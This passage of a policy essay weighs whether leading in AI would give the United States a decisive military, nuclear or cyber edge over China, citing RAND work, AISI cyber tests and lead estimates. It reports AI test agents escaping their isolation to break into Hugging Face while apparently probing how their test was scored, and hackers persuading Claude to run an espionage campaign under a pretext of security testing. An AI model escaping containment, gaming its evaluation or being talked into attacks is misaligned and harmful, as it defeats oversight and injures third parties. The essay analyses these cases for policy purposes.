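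Mateusz makes a related point with three other American wars, in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in all three, and in his view it failed each time. Iraq is an awkward example, since the 2003 invasion removed Saddam in about three weeks and the failure came afterwards, but it does show how different destroying an army is from controlling a country. A supporter of the military premise can answer that the country leading in AI would not need to occupy China, because a credible threat to disarm it would be enough to dictate terms.

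James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, considers how quickly AI could turn designs into military forces in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions about production, and make thousands more to fit the drones into an army in which different groups want different things. Intelligence helps with some of this, but much of the difficulty is getting people to agree. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that doing so depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

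Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this obstacle, and over a decade or more they might. But people have to build the first of them with existing machines, and new weapons also need physical tests. A simulation can replace many test flights when engineers understand the physics well, but it is much less reliable for a sensor that has to find a quiet submarine, because the designers may not know what the simulation leaves out. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

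Fearon does expect AGI to matter in conventional war. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. His most worrying example is Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack. He also thinks that if only one side could find every intruder in its own networks and disable the enemy's command systems, its army could become much stronger, at least for a while. If both sides had AGI, he would expect it to favour the defence, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors could detect them. The most credible form of the military premise is that a lead in AI could help decide who controls Taiwan, which would be very serious for the United States but would not let either country dominate the other.

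### Submarines, mobile launchers and the second strike

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive military advantage. A state deters nuclear attack mainly through its second-strike capability, which means enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. It keeps some of them moving on submarines or trucks so that an enemy cannot find them all.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter most because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Before 1945, Fearon writes, a dispute between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more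 may win even if its army is weaker. AGI could make one side's army far stronger without changing how such disputes are decided. To avoid having to compete in this way, a country would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence, and Fearon expects neither.

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. His essay *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that such a strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. The table lists his main requirements for the strike alongside responses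 suggested by Pimpale, Fearon and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

| Target | What the attacker must do | How AI could help | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Track all of them and destroy them within minutes | Cheaper radar and laser satellites to detect them, and underwater drones to follow them | Drones that imitate submarines; patrols in protected waters, even large lakes |
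| Mobile launchers | Know where each one is at the moment of attack | The same radar satellites, with faster analysis of their images | Decoys, camouflage and more launchers |
| Silos | Score almost direct hits before the missiles leave | More accurate missiles on shorter flight paths | More silos and a higher state of alert |
| Warning and command systems | Delay or confuse the order to retaliate | Discovery of software flaws | Stricter separation from outside networks; backup communications |
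| Surviving missiles | Shoot down those that get through | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit | Decoys, missiles that change course, and delivery by sea or by smuggling |

Pimpale also thinks that accurate, low-yield weapons could cut deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader more willing to order the attack.

The attacker has to meet these requirements together and on the first attempt. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, at least one has a roughly one in ten chance of surviving, and one missile can destroy a city. Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds, but a fault common to many of its weapons would make them much worse. Fearon adds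 that nobody could test such an attack in real conditions, so a leader would have no sound way of knowing the odds. AGI might estimate them, but there would be no past cases to check the estimate against.

Pimpale replies that he expects AI to cut the leader's costs by a factor of ten. Missile defence has long put the defender at a disadvantage because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. His illustrative prices are $10 million for an interceptor and $1 million for a missile. But at those prices, a tenfold cut only brings the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The case he presents as favourable to the attacker, an interceptor at $100,000, requires a hundredfold cut.

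The tenfold cut is itself doubtful. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated all the other costs, the total would fall to between a third and a half of what it is now. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale notes that many parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand. AI could reduce these costs, as well as the extra paperwork that military equipment requires, but Pimpale doesn't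 show that the savings would add up to a tenfold cut without better robots.

AI would also help the defender to hide. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a contest between hiders and finders that dates from the start of the nuclear age. In Ukraine, both armies use many decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. AI could design better decoys, insert false images into an enemy's satellite data, or steer underwater drones that behave like missile submarines. The institute expects any decisive lead in this contest to be short-lived and hard to measure at the time. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that no computer may be able to combine the data from so many sensors.

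However, Fearon is probably too confident when he concludes that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. His argument assumes that the weaker side responds in time. If the leader could build satellites and interceptors for a small fraction of what they would cost the weaker side, the weaker side might know how to respond but be unable to afford it. Some of his countermeasures, such as hiding small nuclear bombs in an enemy's territory before a war, are also alarming. He acknowledges that even a successful effort to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous.

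An American lead in AI would threaten China's nuclear deterrent sooner than a Chinese lead would threaten America's. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and 14 missile submarines, which are very hard to find. The Pentagon estimated in its December 2025 report on China that the Chinese stockpile was in the low 600s in 2024 and on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. This difference makes it harder to defend Bessent's warning about what would happen to the United States if China came first.

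### Imitation and the temptation to strike first

If a new weapon takes five years to develop and deploy, and a rival makes or steals the underlying discovery one year after the leader, the leader has the weapon to itself for only one year unless it can also build faster. RAND researchers describe two views of what would follow from an early lead in AGI. In one, rivals imitate and invest until the lead wears away, as has usually happened with general-purpose technologies. In the other, AGI lets the leader entrench itself until rivals can no longer compete. The second view depends on the self-improvement described earlier, since ordinary industrial leads have seldom had that effect.

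Aschenbrenner himself gives strong reasons to expect imitation. He thought in 2024 that China could make good enough AI chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and easily steal the most important research from American laboratories. If spies stole a finished model, China could begin its own rapid AI self-improvement almost at once. His argument therefore supports better security at least as much as it supports speed, because a laboratory's progress also helps China if spies steal its work. He also wants the laboratories locked down.

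The leading country might also not know that it was ahead. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft picked up the fallout on paper filters. Modern War Institute points out that no filter will detect the first superintelligence. An American president considering an ultimatum to Beijing would have to guess what Chinese laboratories had kept secret, and a wrong guess could start a nuclear war.

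A rival might also attack before the lead becomes decisive. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to become unbeatable, waiting would look worse to them than fighting. They could bomb or sabotage data centres, chip factories and power stations, kill researchers, or launch cyberattacks on the models. Mueller calls this a preventive attack and notes that the leader also has a motive for one, to keep its advantage. These motives depend on what each government believes, so an American programme that would never have produced a decisive weapon could still provoke an attack from a government that thought it would.

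If a lead in AI brings a total military advantage, countries have more reason to race, but also more reason to attack the leader. If the advantage is only moderate, a rival can live with coming second and has little reason to risk war. Mueller does not think an attack is inevitable, because Chinese leaders might be content to follow closely, steal what they can and adopt the technology better than the Americans do.

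Belief in a decisive advantage also affects how people handle a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on a sudden advance towards AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by that belief is itself a serious danger to the United States. It proposes making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could survive someone else's breakthrough without having to win the race or slow it down.

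### What armed forces use frontier models for now

The American armed forces have adopted frontier models quickly. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. Much of what people do on such a site is office work, such as summarising documents and drafting reports.

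Other military uses of AI are closer to combat. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, puts satellite images, radar tracks and other data on one map and helps staff choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven began with older image-recognition software and added language models later. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The model's exact role is not public. Modern War Institute reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would improve awareness and speed up human decisions in nuclear forces. The United States and China have both promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

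Evidence about China comes mostly from public tenders, which show what its armed forces want to buy but leave out secret contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, Georgetown University, 2025) examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups still led, but many younger private companies had also won contracts. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had named DeepSeek's models. It also described a DeepSeek-based system whose developers, at a university in Xi'an, said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, though speed does not show whether the assessments are any good. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024.

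Modern War Institute notes that Chinese analysts have discussed using groups of long-range underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow waters, a capability that could threaten the American nuclear deterrent. On the American side, Pimpale points to the Golden Dome missile defence programme and to plans for radar satellites, with a first launch in 2028. These are plans and early programmes, and neither country has shown that it can track all of the other's submarines or stop a large missile attack.

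Today's military uses of AI are good evidence that it improves existing forces, though outsiders can rarely measure by how much. They are weaker evidence that AI speeds up weapons research, because choosing targets and summarising reports are not research. They give almost no support to the claim of a decisive advantage, because the American and Chinese militaries are buying similar tools, and China's can build on models that anyone may download. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and colleagues at RAND advise the American military to use AI to field more weapons, improve deception, give junior commanders more freedom and strengthen cyber defences, which is advice for fighting an enemy who also has AI.

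Aschenbrenner was writing about systems that do not exist yet, so the absence of a decisive weapon in 2026 does not rule one out by 2035. But if he is right about the physical side, the cost of satellites and interceptors should start to fall steeply well before then in the country with the best models, and the time from design to deployment should shrink from years to months. A superhuman hacking system would need no factories and might appear with much less warning.

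## Whether the leader could attack and defend in cyberspace first

Most cyberattacks take advantage of a mistake in a program, called a flaw or vulnerability. Someone who finds a flaw can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, or tell the program's maker, who corrects it and sends users a patch. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, so a model that is good at finding them helps both.

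The cyber premise is the most concrete part of the argument for urgency. If an American company has a model that finds flaws no other model can, the United States can use it for a while to break into foreign systems or to repair its own. Once a rival has an equally good model, both countries can exploit any flaw that hasn't been repaired. The advantage therefore depends on who has the model first and how many months pass before others catch up. Researchers can measure both at least roughly, which they can't do for most claims about superintelligence.

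### What the tests have measured

The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

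In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole chain. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also became the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

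With only ten attempts each, the difference between six successes and three could easily be luck. A more serious limitation is that these networks have no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself once it is inside a network, but not that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

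AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It gives them shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted.

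These figures are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Leaving any one model out of the February calculation still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5 months.

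Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked the jump differently, by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, so the 2026 jump does not depend on one institute's choice of tasks.

OpenAI made a stronger claim on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. This goes far beyond finishing a course on an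 undefended network. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the work behind that judgement. The label may work as advertising, but it also led OpenAI to withhold the full capability from most of its customers, which a company would be unlikely to do for publicity alone.

### An espionage campaign with an American model

Evidence from real attacks is scarcer. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a spying campaign two months earlier. Hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it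 was doing legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. China rejects such accusations, and Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would have let other security researchers check the attribution. Anthropic's account of what Claude did is more reliable because the company had records of the model's work, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is still its own estimate.

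If Anthropic is right, a Chinese group used AI to spy on foreign organisations, which supports the premise that China is a rival in cyberspace. The case gives less support to the idea that a lead protects the country that holds it, because the hackers used an American model. They needed only an account with the leading company, whether or not China had caught up. Anthropic could at least see what they were doing and ban them, which it could not have done if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

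### The defender's window

American developers have tried to use their lead for defence by giving defenders the most capable models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a few dozen organisations that make or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version to find 271 flaws and fixed them in a single release that month. OpenAI has likewise reserved Astra's full cyber capability for selected users.

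This works only until attackers get an equally good model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that takes for models anyone can download. AISI compared the results of two leading Chinese ones with those of earlier American models. It concluded that the Chinese models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

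| Chinese open-weight model | Result on short cyber tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek's result on the long attack is worse than the headline range suggests, since it did not match a model that was seven months older and not the best available at the time. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

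The 4 to 7 months are an estimate of when a capability becomes available to everyone, not of what the Chinese government's own hackers have, which could be better than any published model. The American models in the comparison were also on general sale, with safeguards, so defenders did not get them first. A similar delay after Mythos Preview would have meant an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether Chinese developers would match so large a jump. A later British and American test, reported by The Decoder, suggests that they were slower this time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

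In a joint statement in June 2026, the intelligence and security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available within the year. CyberScoop notes that they did not cite specific sources. They may have secret evidence, but the public cannot check it.

A few months is a short time to repair the world's software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to produce a patch before it publishes the details. Users then have to install the patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined flaws that the American government had listed as already in use by attackers, which organisations have strong reason to fix quickly. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and around 8 per cent were still unfixed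 after a year.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day it has a new model, the software's maker takes the full 90 days to release a patch, and users install it as quickly as in Verizon's figures. Half the affected systems are then safe after 145 days, or nearly five months. If attackers get an equal model after four months, the patch is only about a month old and most systems are still exposed. If they get it after seven months, the patch is about four months old and most systems are safe, though many are not. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Verizon found that it typically took five days to detect mass attacks on a newly listed flaw.

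The example is too pessimistic for a browser, which updates itself within days, and far too optimistic for a hospital scanner or a water pump, whose owner may not be able to switch it off for repairs. Defenders also won't find every flaw on the first day. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. AI can find flaws and also write and test patches, which should shorten the first stage. Much of the remaining delay comes from staff shortages, old equipment and the fear that an update will break something.

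The window therefore helps large software companies much more than the small organisations that attackers also target. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper from a Washington think tank, expects defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless the government gives them sustained support. The administration seems to share some of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a June 2026 executive order repeatedly mentions infrastructure operators with few resources. It adds that the order sets up classified tests of frontier models, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones.

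In an interview on 20 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. AISI's tests support part of this. The Chinese models it examined are capable, and their safeguards barely hindered its testing. They can also be very cheap to use. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither Chinese model completed it.

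But a better model in San Francisco protects a hospital in Ohio only after somebody uses it to find the hospital's weaknesses and somebody else fixes them. The lead is valuable because it gives them time to do this, so installing patches two months faster would help about as much as extending the lead by two months. Bessent did not say how the people who need the extra time would get it. His claim also fits awkwardly with the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the dangerous model was American.

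### Flaws that governments keep

A government that finds a software flaw may keep it secret and use it for spying, in which case the discovery does nothing for defense. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the group published the exploit a month later. In May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft's patch had been available for two months when WannaCry spread, so slow patching contributed to the damage as well as the NSA's secrecy.

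Anyone who kept a software flaw secret used to be fairly safe in assuming that nobody else would find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for secret flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and found that the flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. Outsiders found only about 6 per cent of them in a given year. AI will probably make the assumption less safe, because two models of similar ability that search the same program are likely to find many of the same flaws, and a second search takes few resources. A flaw that would once have stayed secret for years might then be safe only until the rival's model catches up.

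The leader often has to choose between attack and defense, contrary to the cyber premise that it can do both. Americans and Chinese use many of the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components. If the United States repairs a flaw in one of these, Chinese users get the patch too and American spies lose a way in, but keeping the flaw for its spies leaves American hospitals exposed. Only flaws in software used mainly in China avoid this trade-off. China faces the same choice, and since 2021 it has required software makers to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which could let its hackers see them early.

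### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The leader's own systems can also cause the harm that the lead is supposed to prevent. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

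Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers, did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, a week after the attack ended. It later paused some of its training.

The intrusion is good evidence that frontier models can attack real systems, which AISI's simulations could not establish. It is also evidence against the idea that the country with the best models is the safest, because the first developer to build agents with a new capability must also be the first to contain them, usually before anyone knows how hard that will be. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, China's government would have seen an attack from American machines and might have waited a week for an explanation. It could easily have concluded that the United States had attacked deliberately.

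### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met six technology companies to discuss the companies' safety commitments. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the task force members also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The White House was trying to calm a week of alarm, some of it based on rumour.

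Much of the internet relies on RSA encryption. To break it, an attacker has to find the two very large prime numbers that someone multiplied together, and no known method can do this on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing researcher, wrote on his blog on 24 November that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or two AI laboratories had found a fast method. He later struck the comment out. Four days after it appeared, an app developer posted that a laboratory had broken RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

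Then, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography, which many people mistook for the rumoured discovery. Engineers have been preparing for quantum computers, which could one day break RSA, by designing "post-quantum" systems around different mathematical problems. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind two of these systems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers examined the method and found it far slower, at the sizes people use, than the best known attacks, which are also impractical. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic agreed that its results had no practical consequences today, but said they had lowered its long-term confidence in the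 kind of mathematics both systems use.

The official warnings on 2 December were harder to explain. The NSA called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a joint statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, with milder wording that the White House later repeated. Even there, the agencies confirmed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, though they did not name the systems.

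Eight technology companies supported the call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that he described the briefing as completely separate from Anthropic's papers and advised people to treat RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, another common method, as affected. Cloudflare moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

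Reuters could not reconcile the NSA's warning with the joint statement, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). Both could be true if, for example, the discovery made some encryption weaker but not easy to break. That would matter a great deal to a government that must keep secrets for 30 years, but very little to someone shopping online. This explanation is a guess, because nobody with direct knowledge has said publicly what the discovery is. The evidence for a discovery consists of official statements and the behaviour of companies that have seen more than the public has. Cloudflare's new deadline is probably the strongest evidence, since upgrading early costs money.

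A break in widely used encryption would support the cyber premise far better than a supply of software flaws does. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and no upgrade can protect a message that someone has already copied. Replacing encryption also takes much longer than installing a patch. American federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to upgrade how their most important systems agree on secret keys, until the end of 2031 to upgrade those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for most other systems. A lead of 4 to 7 months would be far too short for defenders to replace their encryption, but it could let an attacker read secrets collected over years. The country that made the discovery might not keep the advantage, though, because a mathematical method may fit in a short document that a spy can steal.

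*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reports in The New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA, before its public warning, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. A small, separate team in close contact with the agency would do any further work. The NSA had reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards itself and was keeping the results secret. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. If the reports are accurate, part of a government that says it cannot risk a pause on AI asked for one in the field where a discovery could be most valuable to its spies. The agency may have feared that a discovery would leak, or it may have wanted to keep the discovery for itself.

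## How long the American lead is, and what a delay would cost

Trump relied on the delay premise when he opposed a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that the United States could not risk losing its lead over China (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). The premise is easier to test than most of the argument because it compares two lengths of time, the lead and the delay. A country several months ahead would still lead after a two-week delay, but not after a two-year one. However, researchers measure the lead in different ways, and their estimates range from almost nothing to more than a year.

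### Months behind

The most direct way to measure the American lead is to take a new Chinese model and find out how long ago an American model first did equally well. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

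In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a gap of only four months between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models. This figure covered only the period since January, and Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so the gap is a rough measure of the American lead. It is only rough because some open-weight models are American and because, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

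Newer results on particular skills show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, close to AISI's range, and about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these figures are backward-looking. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index in June 2026, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that an American model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. By June the best American model had reached 60, and nobody could know then how long a Chinese model would take to do the same.

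Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend heavily on the method, even within Epoch AI's own data. The four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. The frontier may have moved faster than usual in early 2026, or the two averages may treat the time between releases differently.

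Estimates of the lead also depend on which tests are used. Developers can train their models on published tests, sometimes without meaning to, which raises the scores without making the models much more capable. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests, compared with private ones, understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This may be why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uses some tests of its own, put DeepSeek about eight months behind in May 2026. A participant in an online discussion of that result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, pointed out that it could also be described as American models doing best on tests that only the American government can run. Private tests are harder to cheat on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes or bias.

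Finally, Epoch dates models by their public release. American laboratories often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, though the figure is a personal estimate. Amodei gave a similar range in November 2026, writing that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

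Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead, and four is a cautious one. It is less clear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes the alarm in the United States in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 after American models had been pulling ahead for months. In December a columnist in the Hindustan Times claimed that the lead was widening.

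### Scores, chips and money

By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the report found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 per cent as of March 2026.

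The Index based this comparison on ratings from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models had ratings of about 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and a model with that lead wins roughly 56 per cent of the votes against the other. The percentage gap means very little, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any votes, but it would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent.

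Voters on Arena also ask many ordinary questions that a weaker model can answer well, so two models can score almost equally there and still be months apart on difficult work. Chinese models can now do some of that difficult work too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. The small gap on Arena may matter more to a company choosing a model. But the military and cyber premises depend on what the best model can do that others can't, so the gap in months is the better guide for assessing them.

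Money and chips are inputs, so they are better evidence of where the lead may go than of where it is. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Stanford's Index puts the Chinese figure at $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to one. Yet the United States produced only 50 notable models to China's 30. The investment figures exclude what large companies spend from their own profits. They also exclude government money, and Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

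Compute is the most useful of the inputs because researchers can convert it into time. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP thinks this advantage should produce a lead of only about 13 months, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months.

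The measured lead is only about half of that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens the Chinese laboratories' lag by 6.5 months. Although the figures add up, IFP had little direct evidence on distillation, so its estimate offers a plausible explanation of the seven-month gap but little independent confirmation of it.

### What a pause would cost

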